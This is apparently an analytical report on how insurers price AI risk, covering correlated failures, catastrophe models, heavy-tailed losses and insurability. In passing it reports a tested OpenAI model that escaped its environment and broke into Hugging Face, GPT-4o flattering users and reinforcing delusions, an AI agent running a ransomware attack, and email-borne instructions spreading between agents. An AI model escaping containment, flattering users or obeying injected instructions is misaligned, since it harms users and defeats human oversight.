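Insurers can underprice a risk even if their estimates are accurate on average. Suppose the true expected loss is $50,000, and insurers' independent estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of $15,000. If three insurers compete and the one with the lowest estimate wins, the winning estimate will average about $37,300. With ten insurers, it will average about $26,900. More competition makes the winning estimate less accurate unless insurers allow for this effect, known as the winner's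 curse. An insurer may also underprice on purpose to gain market share. Trout lists this among the failures that critics of insurance as a form of regulation have documented.

Pricing by revenue or headcount can lead insurers to charge the same premium to companies with very different AI risks. According to Proeve, insurers price ordinary technology policies with an AI endorsement on revenue or headcount, industry and past claims, without assessing how the client's models behave. Suppose 100 software companies have the same revenue, but 90 have an expected AI loss of $5,000 each and the other ten have one of $75,000 each. The average expected loss is $12,000, so an insurer that spends 60 per cent of premiums on claims charges every company $20,000.

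The price may be right for the group as a whole, but as an estimate of one company's risk it would be 2.4 times the correct figure for the safer companies and about a sixth of it for the others. If a company's revenue doubled while its AI stayed the same, its premium could double too.

### The losses above the limit

Suppose an AI company has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $500 million one. Its expected loss is $520,000, nearly all of it from the larger event. With a $5 million limit and no deductible, the insurer's expected payment is

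0.02 × $1 million + 0.001 × $5 million = $25,000.

The premium therefore reflects less than 5 per cent of the expected harm. If the chance of the larger event doubled, the expected harm would nearly double to $1.02 million, but the insurer's expected payment would rise only to $30,000. Normal variation in expenses and profit could easily hide that increase.

Prices for several limits would be more informative than a price for one. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 with a $5 million limit and $125,000 with a $10 million limit. The insurer charges $25,000 for the second $5 million, which it would have to pay in full for any loss of $10 million or more. It must therefore think the yearly chance of such a loss is at most $25,000 ÷ $5 million, or 0.5 per cent. If only 40 per cent of the extra premium is for expected losses, that maximum falls to 0.2 per cent. The method works only up to the highest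 limit on sale, which for Armilla is $25 million.

### The case for trusting the price

An insurer loses money if it charges too little and loses customers to rivals if it charges too much. A developer's own risk assessment has no comparable check, and a developer has more reason to be optimistic than an insurer does. The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers are in a race that pushes them to put new capabilities ahead of safety, and that competitors capture much of the benefit of any company's safety research.

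Insurers can also ask for information that the public never sees, and refuse to quote without it. A journalist or regulator might struggle to get the same access. Armilla reviews the technical details of each system before pricing it and, according to FF News, can draw on more than 500 earlier evaluations.

Differences between one insurer's prices may be more reliable evidence of the losses it expects than the prices themselves. Suppose an insurer charges a company $100,000 to cover an agent that makes payments alone and $60,000 if a person approves them, on otherwise identical terms. Most of the loading is probably similar in both quotes, so the $40,000 difference is good evidence that the insurer thinks human approval prevents losses, although it also includes any saving from holding less capital.

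### Why the evidence is weak so far

The financial stake is weaker when a coverholder sets the price. Coverholders typically earn commission on the premiums they collect, so they gain from selling more policies, and they may bear little of the loss. The insurers behind them can require them to take a share of the risk, pay part of the commission only if claims stay low, or withdraw. AIUC, Armilla and Testudo would make their prices more credible by publishing how much they lose when claims exceed expectations.

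Insurers' access to private information is also limited. Proeve writes that clients fear insurers will use internal data against them in a claim dispute. He also learned at a cyber insurance agency that insurers may prefer not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing can itself face a claim. For the most capable models, the developer may refuse access. Pocock, of Gallagher Re, points out that Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model kept it from people whom reinsurers rely on to evaluate such systems. An insurer in that position has to raise its uncertainty charge or decline the risk, and neither reveals much about the model.

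Proeve hasn't seen anyone publicly demonstrate how to get from a test result to the frequency and cost of losses, and then to the risk of a whole portfolio. Insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, which gives them a reason to be accurate but doesn't give them the data they need. Those losses also come late, since liability cases can take years.

The companies that buy cover are also a selected group, because insurers decline some applicants. Suppose 100 companies apply, of which 80 have an expected loss of $10,000 and 20 have one of $100,000. If the insurer uses an audit to identify and decline the riskier 20, its prices will reflect an expected loss of $10,000, although the average across all applicants is $28,000. Premiums could therefore fall because insurers have become better at identifying and declining riskier companies.

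### What insurers would have to publish

The most useful single number for insurers to publish would be the share of each premium they expect to pay in claims. In the earlier example, A would publish 25 per cent and B 60 per cent, making their disagreement obvious. If the agent handles 500,000 requests a year, A expects to pay 5 cents in claims per request and B 12 cents.

To interpret these figures, an outsider would also need to know the limit, deductible and exclusions, how much the customer uses AI, and how many applicants the insurer declined. The insurer's low and high estimates would show how much of the price is for uncertainty, and prices at several limits would show how it thinks losses are distributed. For a technology policy with an AI endorsement, the outsider would need to see the AI premium separately.

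Some of this may eventually become public for HSB's product, because US states often require insurers to file their rates and the reasoning behind them. Lloyd's insurers sell most of their US policies as surplus lines, which are generally exempt from this requirement. A regulator could collect the same figures from these insurers in confidence and publish averages.

Outsiders would then need claims data to check the estimates. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled partly on aviation's system for reporting safety problems, which could supply some of the missing data on outcomes. With 1,000 similar and independent policies, one year of claims would probably show which estimate was closer, because A would expect about 50 claims and B about 120. With 20 policies, A would expect one claim and B between two and three, so a year with two claims would fit either estimate.

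## Simulating one failure that hits many policyholders

A year of claims from 1,000 AI policies is good evidence about the risk only if the claims are independent. If many policyholders rely on one supplier, the insurer may see few claims for ten years and several hundred in the eleventh. Insurers need to estimate that loss before it happens, so they simulate it by imagining an event, working out which policyholders it would affect, and adding up the resulting payouts.

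### How losses arrive together

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 per cent of foundation model deployments. A flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every product built on it. The size of such an event depends partly on how the three companies divide that 80 per cent. If their shares are equal, a flaw at one company could affect up to about 27 per cent of deployments. If one has 60 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, a flaw at the largest could affect up to 60 per cent. Each company also runs several models, and a flaw may affect only one.

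A model can also become unavailable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it three days later, and brought it back on 1 July with new safeguards after negotiations with the US government. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes the withdrawal as the first time the government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but losing a model after a year of use would cost a business much more.

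Companies that use competing models may still share a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 per cent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on, so an outage at one of them could stop agents built on several models. Companies may also share a tool. A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building agents, could have leaked customer data from every agent made with it. Security researchers found most known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them on a large scale.

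Models from different developers share some weaknesses. For example, instructions hidden in an email might make an agent pass them on to other agents. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but Trout and colleagues know of none that caused a major loss. The models may also be growing more alike. Gallagher Re warns that developers who tune their models to the same narrow benchmarks can erase useful differences between them, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

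A court ruling can affect every policyholder in a country, whichever model they use. If an appeal court decides that companies are strictly liable for what their AI agents tell customers, thousands of firms immediately face larger claims, including claims over earlier statements, and no software update can fix that. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

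The last route is interaction among agents. If every hotel in a city had an agent that set prices by watching the others, the agents could together drive prices down to almost nothing in an afternoon, even if each worked well when tested alone. Trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes in financial markets in a similar way. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a mild feedback loop of this kind in 2023. Users coaxed it into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online, where the chatbot found them and became easier to coax. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people study failures among multiple agents full-time, so underwriters have almost no research to draw on.

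### What two bad updates show

In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to be more agreeable. Many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions, and OpenAI reversed the update a week later. The episode shows that one company's deliberate decision can change how a model treats very many people at once. The model kept working, so an insurer that watched only for outages would have missed the change. Trout and colleagues describe complaints about the update but don't estimate losses, so the episode doesn't show that such a change produces many insurance claims.

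The other common example, which doesn't involve an AI model, is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, a figure Xu and colleagues list as disputed. The outage shows that an ordinary mistake by one supplier, with no attacker, can hurt unrelated businesses on the same day.

The CrowdStrike outage is a weaker guide to what an AI failure would cost. CrowdStrike's software runs so deep in the operating system that its failure crashed the whole computer, whereas an airline whose chatbot fails can still sell tickets and fly planes. The comparison will become closer if airlines let AI agents run bookings and crew schedules. An insurer's loss can also be much smaller than Delta's $500 million. Under a policy with a $25 million limit, the insurer would have paid at most 5 per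 cent of that.

### AI-assisted attacks on ordinary software

An insurer can face AI-related losses from many clients at once even if those clients use no AI, because cyber policies cover break-ins to ordinary software and attackers now use AI to carry them out. Laux and colleagues at the cyber modelling company CyberCube describe an attacker with little skill who used AI tools to get into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries in January and February 2026. The tools found devices with exposed controls and weak passwords, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the product. A person would have taken much longer to do this on the same scale.

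By July 2026, an AI agent had carried out a ransomware attack, known as JadePuffer, from the first break-in to the ransom demand. In the same month, an OpenAI model being tested found previously unknown software bugs, escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If an attacker used AI to find an unknown flaw in a common operating system, the insurer's exposure would depend on how many clients ran that system, so a map of which clients use which AI models would not help estimate it.

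For cyber insurance as a whole, CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports a modelled 25 per cent chance each year that claims exceed an insurer's plan by at least 10 per cent of premiums. The chance of a 20-point excess is 10 per cent, and that of a 30-point excess is in the low single digits. In 2019, when ransomware spread, US cyber insurers' loss ratios rose by 30 points on average. If the chance of such a year is 3 per cent, it should happen about once in 33 years. The 2019 rise doesn't refute the model, but it gives some reason to suspect that its estimate is too low.

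CyberCube's catastrophe model also has a "High" setting for periods when attacks become easier. Insurers have to decide whether AI has created such a period. The Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that actuaries revisit their assumptions about frequency, and puts insured ransomware losses at $500 million in 2019 and $4 billion to $6 billion in 2025. Competition has pushed cyber prices down, so lower premiums probably don't mean that risk has fallen. In May 2026, Lloyd's rated the adequacy of those prices as "Marginal" and expected them to weaken rapidly, according to *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026).

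### The risk that pooling leaves behind

Selling more policies doesn't remove the risk of a shared failure, and Xu and colleagues' formula shows how much remains. Let q be the chance of a year with a shared failure. Let μ₀ be the average payment per policy in an ordinary year, and μ₁ the average in a shared-failure year. Within each type of year, claims are independent. For N policies, the variance of the average payment is

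[(1 − q)σ₀² + qσ₁²] ÷ N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²,

where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of one policy's payment in the two types of year. The first part is the ordinary risk that pooling reduces. The second part comes from not knowing which type of year it will be, and it doesn't contain N.

To derive the second part, write d for μ₁ − μ₀. The long-run average payment is μ₀ + qd. An ordinary year falls below that average by qd, and a shared-failure year exceeds it by (1 − q)d. Squaring the two gaps and weighting each by its probability gives

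(1 − q)(qd)² + q((1 − q)d)² = q(1 − q)d².

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies and every claim costs $1 million. In an ordinary year 1 per cent of policyholders claim, so μ₀ is $10,000. In a shared-failure year 20 per cent claim, so μ₁ is $200,000 and the insurer pays $200 million. If such a year has a 1 per cent chance, then

expected payment per policy = 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $11,900,

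remaining standard deviation = √(0.01 × 0.99) × $190,000 ≈ $18,900.

| Policies sold | Standard deviation from independent claims | Standard deviation from the shared failure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,700 | $18,900 | $21,700 |
| 1,000 | $3,400 | $18,900 | $19,200 |
| 10,000 | $1,100 | $18,900 | $18,900 |

An insurer that spends 65 per cent of its premiums on claims would charge about $18,300 per policy, and the bad year would use up almost eleven years of premiums. Xu and colleagues also prove that if an insurer's assets stay clearly below μ₁ per policy, its chance of running out of money is at least q, however large the pool. In this example, an insurer with much less than $200,000 per policy has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, twice what the usual once-in-200-years standard allows. If it sold ten times as many policies, the bad year would cost $2 billion.

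Xu and colleagues suggest limiting the expected shared loss, which is the probability of the failure times its cost. That limit is not enough by itself, because the expected shared loss here is $2 million a year, and an insurer could meet a $5 million cap and still be unable to pay $200 million if the failure happened.

The price also depends on the probability of the shared failure, which nobody has measured. The expected payment is $10,380 per policy if the failure happens once in 500 years and $19,500 if it happens once in 20 years. In either case, the insurer will probably receive about ten claims next year.

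### The steps of a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model replaces the single shared failure with a list of possible events, each with its own probability and cost. For AI, the insurer first maps which clients depend on which models, cloud services and tools. It then chooses events, such as a day-long outage at a named cloud company, and assigns each a yearly probability. Next, it estimates each client's loss and applies the deductible, the limit and any exclusions. Finally, it adds up the payments.

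The next table works through an invented portfolio of 1,000 policies, each with a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit.

| Event | Yearly chance | Clients with a loss | Loss per client | Insurer pays per client | Insurer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long cloud outage | 10% | 180 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $1.8 million |
| Faulty model update | 2% | 40 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $10 million |
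| Ruling that widens liability | 1% | 50 | $550,000 | $500,000 | $25 million |
| Data leak through a shared tool | 0.5% | 50 | $3 million | $1 million | $50 million |

Multiplying each total by its yearly chance and adding the results gives an average cost of $880,000 a year, or $880 per policy. Insurers also want to know the loss they have a 1 in 100 chance of reaching in a year. The chance of an event costing at least $25 million is 1.5 per cent, and the chance of one costing $50 million is 0.5 per cent, so the 1-in-100 loss is $25 million. If the chance of the data leak were 1 per cent instead, the 1-in-100 loss would double to $50 million, but the average cost would rise by only $250 per policy.

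That half of a percentage point would have to come from someone's opinion. Other inputs have better support:

| Input | What data can supply | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Which suppliers a client uses | What the client uses them for, and whether its backups work |
| Events | Past outages and known flaws | Failures that have never happened |
| Probabilities | How often cloud services go down briefly | Almost everything rarer |
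| Policy terms | Deductibles and limits | How courts will read unclear wording |
| Losses | Costs of past incidents at single firms | Costs when hundreds of firms need help at once |

The gap in the first row is a particular problem. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show whether it uses it for, say, drafting emails or paying suppliers. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track what share of agents relies on the same models, clouds and data sources, which they say nobody does systematically.

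Modellers faced the same difficulty with cyber risk. In 2019, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and CyberCube ran 23 catastrophe scenarios on a hypothetical $2.6 billion cyber portfolio and estimated the frequency and severity of each (Claims Journal, *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk*, 2019). The costliest scenario was widespread data loss caused by a leading operating system provider. Insurance Journal reported that the modellers expected it less than once in 300 years. Cyber insurers had far less than 300 years of records, so that estimate had to rest on a model of how such a failure might happen.

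### What the industry has published

For natural catastrophes, modelling companies publish all the main results. Verisk puts average insured losses worldwide at $171 billion a year, the 1-in-100-year loss at $477 billion and the 1-in-250-year loss at $606 billion, according to Carrier Management (2026). CyberCube's AI framework, also from 2026, has no such figures. It sorts AI events into six families:

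- legal trouble from the way a developer built a model
- wrong output
- bad automated decisions
- physical harm
- attacks that use or exploit AI
- failures in the AI supply chain

It also includes a blank grid where insurers can mark which of their policies would respond to each family. This is useful for the first two steps of a model, but others must estimate the probabilities and losses.

CyberCube used a model to estimate the effects of a real cloud failure, the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. It estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million and nearly 70,000 affected organisations, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Insurance loss estimated for outage at AWS* (2025). The high loss estimate is about 15 times the low one, even though the modellers knew which company had failed and when. An estimate for an AI failure that hasn't happened should be at least as uncertain.

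According to industry assessments cited by Insurance Business, a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider caused $5 billion to $15 billion in losses. Munich Re pointed to the outage as evidence of what happens when insurers and businesses rely on the same few suppliers. This range is far above CyberCube's for the October outage, but the two aren't comparable because the November figure may include uninsured losses.

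The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), a trade body for underwriting firms at Lloyd's, lists more varied AI loss scenarios. In one, an airport's AI baggage or ticketing system fails and delayed passengers claim on their travel insurance. In another, an AI system contaminates drinking water. In 2025, the association asked members to rate such scenarios and received 144 responses spread over 65 of them. On a five-point scale, respondents gave downtime caused by an AI malfunction 3.42 for plausibility and 2.87 for size. Over a third thought it would cost around 15 per cent of a typical policy limit, while a quarter thought it could reach the full limit.

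The association makes clear that these ratings are opinions, and no more than 19 people answered for any one scenario. The ratings also concern the loss on a typical policy. A loss of 15 per cent of the limit is minor for one client, but if 500 clients with $10 million limits each suffer that loss on the same day, the insurer owes $750 million.

Lloyd's requires every syndicate, the investor-backed units that take on risk in its market, to estimate its losses from a set of disasters. The compulsory scenarios for 2026, listed in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, include cyber, hurricanes and earthquakes but don't name AI. Syndicates also report on scenarios they define themselves, which could include an AI failure. Lloyd's began updating its cyber scenarios in late 2025. In May 2026, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority ran a three-week live exercise for insurers that simulated a market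 downturn and a systemic cyber event affecting manufacturers. The exercise tested how firms respond, so it doesn't provide a probability for any of the events.

Some published figures are too broad for pricing. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a major cyber attack on financial services could cost the world $3.5 trillion in lost economic output over five years (CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes the scenario). Insurers would not owe most of that amount. To use the figure, an underwriter would still have to estimate how many of its clients would claim and how much each policy would pay.

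According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re points out that current evaluations of AI models don't show whether failures would be correlated across clients. An underwriter could measure part of this by giving two models the same questions. If each gets 4 per cent wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.16 per cent of questions. If instead both are wrong on 2 per cent, half of each model's errors are shared, and spreading clients across the two models will reduce accumulation less than it appears to.

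### Whether accumulation is still low

Trout and colleagues judge accumulation from AI to be "currently low or manageable through exclusions". These are separate claims, and the evidence that accumulation is currently low is better than I would expect from a market this young.

Most companies still use AI for fairly narrow tasks. Most developers of AI applications also keep a backup with a second provider, so an outage at one doesn't have to stop them. CyberCube expected losses from the Amazon outage to fall towards the lower end of its range, according to Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have 'moderate' insurance impact*.

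Fast repairs also reduce losses. The airline refund agent from the earlier example handles 100,000 requests a year and causes one $500 loss per 10,000 requests. If a bad update makes such losses ten times as frequent for a week, the extra cost is about $865 per airline, or $865,000 across 1,000 similar policies. If nobody notices for three months, the total extra cost is about $11 million.

Backups work much better against outages than against wrong answers. Suppose that 300 policyholders use one provider and 80 per cent of them have a working backup. An outage leaves 60 of them without a model. The other 240 could also overload the second provider by switching to it all at once. If the model instead starts giving subtly wrong answers, all 300 are exposed until somebody notices. Trout and colleagues add that model providers don't yet have the cloud companies' record of staying online.

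Frequent updates also add risk, because each one can introduce a new fault. A repair cannot recall leaked data or reverse a court ruling.

The lack of a major loss so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Businesses have used generative AI widely for about four years. If a large shared failure had a 5 per cent chance each year, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of going four years without one. The yearly chance is also unlikely to stay constant. Business spending on the most capable AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025, and Trout and colleagues expect accumulation to increase quickly as companies give agents more important work.

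The second claim, that exclusions make the risk manageable, holds only for policies that contain them. Trout and colleagues themselves think that most of insurers' exposure to agents is silent, meaning that it comes from policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. An insurer may have a careful exclusion in its 50 AI policies but none in the 50,000 older policies under which it could also have to pay.

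### Limits and exclusions

Insurers currently control accumulation mainly by offering little cover. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and that no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of many clients depending on one model. Even with a $1 million limit on each policy, an insurer with 1,000 policies could owe $1 billion if one failure hit them all.

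A sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss, targets the problem more directly. In the example of 1,000 policies, suppose the insurer pays at most $250,000 for any claim caused by a shared model failure, and all 200 claims in the bad year have that cause. The insurer then pays $50 million in the bad year instead of $200 million, and its clients bear the other $150 million. The standard deviation that pooling can't remove drops from $18,900 to about $4,000 per policy, while the expected payment drops only from $11,900 to $10,400.

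Fully excluding shared failures would lower the expected payment to about $10,000, the same as if they never happened, so the premium would no longer reflect their risk. Xu and colleagues favour combining limits and exclusions with reinsurance or a public backstop, so that somebody pays for part of the shared loss.

Exclusions for faulty models are also hard to apply, because the claims adjuster has to show that the error came from the provider's model and not from the client's instructions, data or software. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the same requests on the model alone, then checking the client's training data and the documents its system retrieved. They consider such an exclusion effectively unenforceable without detailed logs. The adjuster would also need the version of the model that failed. If the provider had replaced it within a week, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update,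 an insurer facing 200 claims might no longer be able to test it.

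## Why pricing can break down for catastrophic losses

Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client, so insurers haven't yet had to price larger losses. The argument that they couldn't do so has five premises:

| Premise | Is this a problem of knowledge or of insurance? |
|---|---|
| Few or no such losses have happened | Knowledge |
| The technology keeps changing | Knowledge |
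| Losses have a heavy tail | Both |
| One cause hits many policyholders | Mainly insurance |
| The loss exceeds what anyone could pay | Insurance |

If shared causes and a lack of capital were the only obstacles, catastrophe cover might be expensive or unavailable, but underwriters could still estimate the risk soundly. A government could solve the shortage of capital by promising to pay for losses, but it would know no more than an insurer about how likely they are.

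The lack of past losses is harder to overcome. If the yearly risk of an AI disaster were 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would be 90 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely help an underwriter choose between the two risk figures, although the expected loss is ten times as large at the higher one. Much of that record would also come from systems that were outdated by then.

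Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes AI risk as Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody can reliably estimate its probability or severity. Tran still expects private insurers to cope with simpler harms, such as losses from chatbot hallucinations, where it is easy to identify the victims and measure the loss.

An insurer that knew the probability of a shared failure could charge for it and hold enough capital to cover the claims, even though selling more policies can't remove the risk. But if the potential losses are large enough, insurers can't hold enough capital. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. They estimate US losses at tens of billions of dollars from the CrowdStrike outage, about $150 billion from the 9/11 attacks, and about $20 trillion from COVID-19.

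### A heavy tail in numbers

Actuaries often use a Pareto distribution to describe losses with a heavy tail. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is

P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^α,

where α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1, a loss is half as likely to exceed $20 million as $10 million. With an exponent of 1.5, it is about a third as likely.

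The average loss is α ÷ (α − 1) million dollars if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. If the insurer pays at most L million dollars, its average payment in millions is

1 + (1 − L^(1 − α)) ÷ (α − 1),

or 1 + ln L when α is exactly 1.

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Chance of a loss above $50 million | Average with a $50 million cap | Average with a $50 billion cap | Average with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
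| 1.5 | $1.6 million | 0.3% | $2.7 million | $3.0 million | $3 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | 1.4% | $4.2 million | $7.6 million | $11 million |
| 1 | $2.0 million | 2% | $4.9 million | $11.8 million | Infinite |

The average loss can be infinite even though every individual loss is finite. With an exponent of 1, losses between $1 million and $2 million add about $0.7 million to the average. Losses between $2 million and $4 million add the same amount, as do losses between $4 million and $8 million. Without a cap, this continues for every further doubling, so the average grows without limit.

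The median losses in the table are close together, so an insurer can learn little from ordinary claims about which row applies. If the true exponent is 1.1, an insurer that estimates it from 30 claims could easily get anything from 0.7 to 1.5. An exponent of 1.5 implies an average loss of $3 million, while 0.7 implies an infinite one. About half the time, the largest of the 30 claims would be below $31 million, even though 61 per cent of the expected loss comes from the part of losses above $50 million. The insurer would also be assuming that losses larger than any it had seen follow the same curve as smaller ones.

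### What a limit hides

A $50 million limit largely solves the underwriter's problem, because the average payment per loss is then between $2.7 million and $4.9 million, whichever of the three exponents is right. An underwriter who knew how often losses happen could base the price on $4.9 million and overestimate the average payment by less than a factor of two.

The same limit makes the price a poor guide to catastrophes, as the $5 million limit did in an earlier example. Lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 1 raises the average loss from $11 million to infinity, but it changes the insurer's average payment by only 16 per cent.

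The underwriter might also be almost sure that the exponent is 1.5 but see a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is 1. Even that small chance makes the average uncapped loss infinite, because the average is infinite when the exponent is 1. But the average payment under the policy rises by only about $2,200, or less than 0.1 per cent.

### Weitzman on uncertain tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman finds a similar problem in the economics of climate change. He asks how much consumption people should give up today to have one extra guaranteed unit of it in the future. The answer depends on how likely they think they are to be desperately poor by then.

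In his main example, the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose width people have to estimate from a limited number of observations. Since the true curve may be wider than the data suggest, their forecast has to average over many possible curves, including some very wide ones. This average is a Student's t distribution, which has a much heavier tail than any single bell curve. Growth at least five standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million under a bell curve of known width, but about 1 in 3,700 under a t distribution based on roughly ten observations.

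Weitzman then multiplies the probability of each fall in consumption by the value of an extra unit of consumption after such a fall. The probability shrinks as a power of the size of the fall, as in a Pareto distribution, while the value grows exponentially, because people who have almost nothing would benefit enormously from a little more. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the shrinking probability, so the sum over all possible falls is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough for the sum to be finite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

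The theorem assumes that people remain averse to risk however poor they become, and that nothing they know in advance rules out a total collapse or a very wide spread of outcomes. Weitzman avoids an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he links to the value people place on avoiding the end of civilisation. The result depends heavily on that value, which nobody can measure. If it is 1,000 times current consumption, people would give up 83 per cent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 100 times, the same formula gives 33 per cent.

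Weitzman accepts that the problem disappears when a risk can affect only a small part of what someone owns. A $50 million policy limit has this effect for a large insurer, but it does not protect society from losses above the limit.

He lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, though in 2009 he considered climate change more worrying than any of them. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and no settled theory sets an upper limit on the damage it could do.

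### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that the dismal theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy or people are extremely averse to risk. He also rejects the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰. In two databases of past collapses in consumption, he finds tails too thin for the theorem to hold, but past economic disasters may be a poor guide to a new technology.

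Nordhaus illustrates the difference between weak and strong tail dominance with a building code that sets how far houses must be from an earthquake fault. Under weak dominance, the required distance increases as the code accounts for rarer earthquakes, but it eventually levels off. Under strong dominance, it keeps growing without limit, from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and beyond.

He adds that the right decision can be clear even if the expected loss isn't. For example, if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies. An insurer deciding whether to require a safeguard could similarly ignore disasters that the safeguard wouldn't prevent.

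Weitzman answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He says that his main ideas don't depend on the particular mathematics, and points out that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same kind of utility function that Nordhaus criticises for producing extreme results. To Weitzman, this shows how much any estimate depends on assumptions about extremes.

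The Pareto example supports both Nordhaus and Weitzman. With an exponent of 1.1, the average loss rises from $4.2 million with a $50 million cap to $7.6 million with a $50 billion cap and $11 million with no cap. This is weak dominance, because the tail matters a great deal but the average stays finite even without a cap. With an exponent of 0.5, the average is $446 million with a $50 billion cap and $20 billion with a $100 trillion cap, which is roughly a year of world output. Nordhaus is right that a realistic cap makes the average finite, but the choice of cap then largely determines that average, as Weitzman warned.

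### When sharing a risk makes it worse

Insurers normally deal with large risks by sharing them. If two insurers each take half of the other's risk, each bears the average of two losses. That average exceeds a very large amount mainly when one of the losses is more than twice that amount. With a tail exponent of 1.5, each loss is about 35 per cent as likely to exceed the doubled amount as the original amount. Since either loss could do so, sharing cuts each insurer's chance of a very large loss to about 71 per cent of what it was. With an exponent of 1, sharing makes no difference to that chance, and with an exponent of 0.5, it raises the chance by about 41 per cent, even though the losses are independent.

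*Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks* (2017) points out that, with tails this heavy, sharing independent risks can be worse than sharing dependent ones. Perfectly dependent risks add up, so sharing them leaves each insurer no better or worse off. The paper also reports that earlier research found tail exponents below 1 for some insured catastrophes.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden show in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* that insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to share them through reinsurance, even when the market as a whole has enough capital to do so. This "nondiversification trap" can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning their owners can lose only the capital they put in.

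A simplified example, in which all losses are the same size, shows why insurers might not share risks even when sharing could make them safer. Each insurer has $15 million of capital and one client with a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million loss, so an insurer on its own has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If six insurers share their risks equally, any client's loss costs each of them $16.7 million and they all fail. The chance of that is almost 6 per cent. With seven insurers, each pays only $14.3 million, so the group fails only if two or more clients have losses, and the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. No insurer wants to start sharing, because the risk of failure is higher than it would be alone until a seventh insurer joins.

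Limited liability gives each insurer another reason to stay out of the group of seven. An insurer on its own expects to lose only $150,000 a year, because its clients bear any losses above $15 million. In the group, it expects to pay nearly $1 million and would need a higher premium to cover that. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency may have to bring insurers together.

Later work limits how far this applies. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) finds that insurers prefer to share losses when the average loss is finite, but not when it is infinite. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (Nguyen, Wirjanto and Yang, 2025) shows how to design a pool for heavy-tailed losses that maximizes its members' gains from sharing, and applies the method to US flood insurance data. AI insurers don't have comparable data for designing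 a pool. But policy limits cap each payment, so a large enough pool of independent AI policies would still reduce risk.

The price of catastrophe cover may depend heavily on how scarce capital is. *The market for catastrophe risk*, a study of cover for natural disasters, finds that premiums are high relative to expected losses and that most insurers buy little reinsurance against the largest events. It considers eight explanations and favours restrictions on the supply of capital.

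### Applying the criteria of insurability

In 1982, the insurance researcher Baruch Berliner proposed nine criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. The table applies them to the risk that an airline's AI agent sometimes pays refunds it shouldn't, and to the risk that terrorists use an AI system to help start a pandemic.

| Criterion | Wrong refunds | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
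| Losses are random | Mostly | No, attackers cause them on purpose |
| The largest possible loss is manageable | Yes, if the payment system limits refunds | No, it could be trillions of dollars |
| The average loss is moderate | Yes, about $500 | Unknown |
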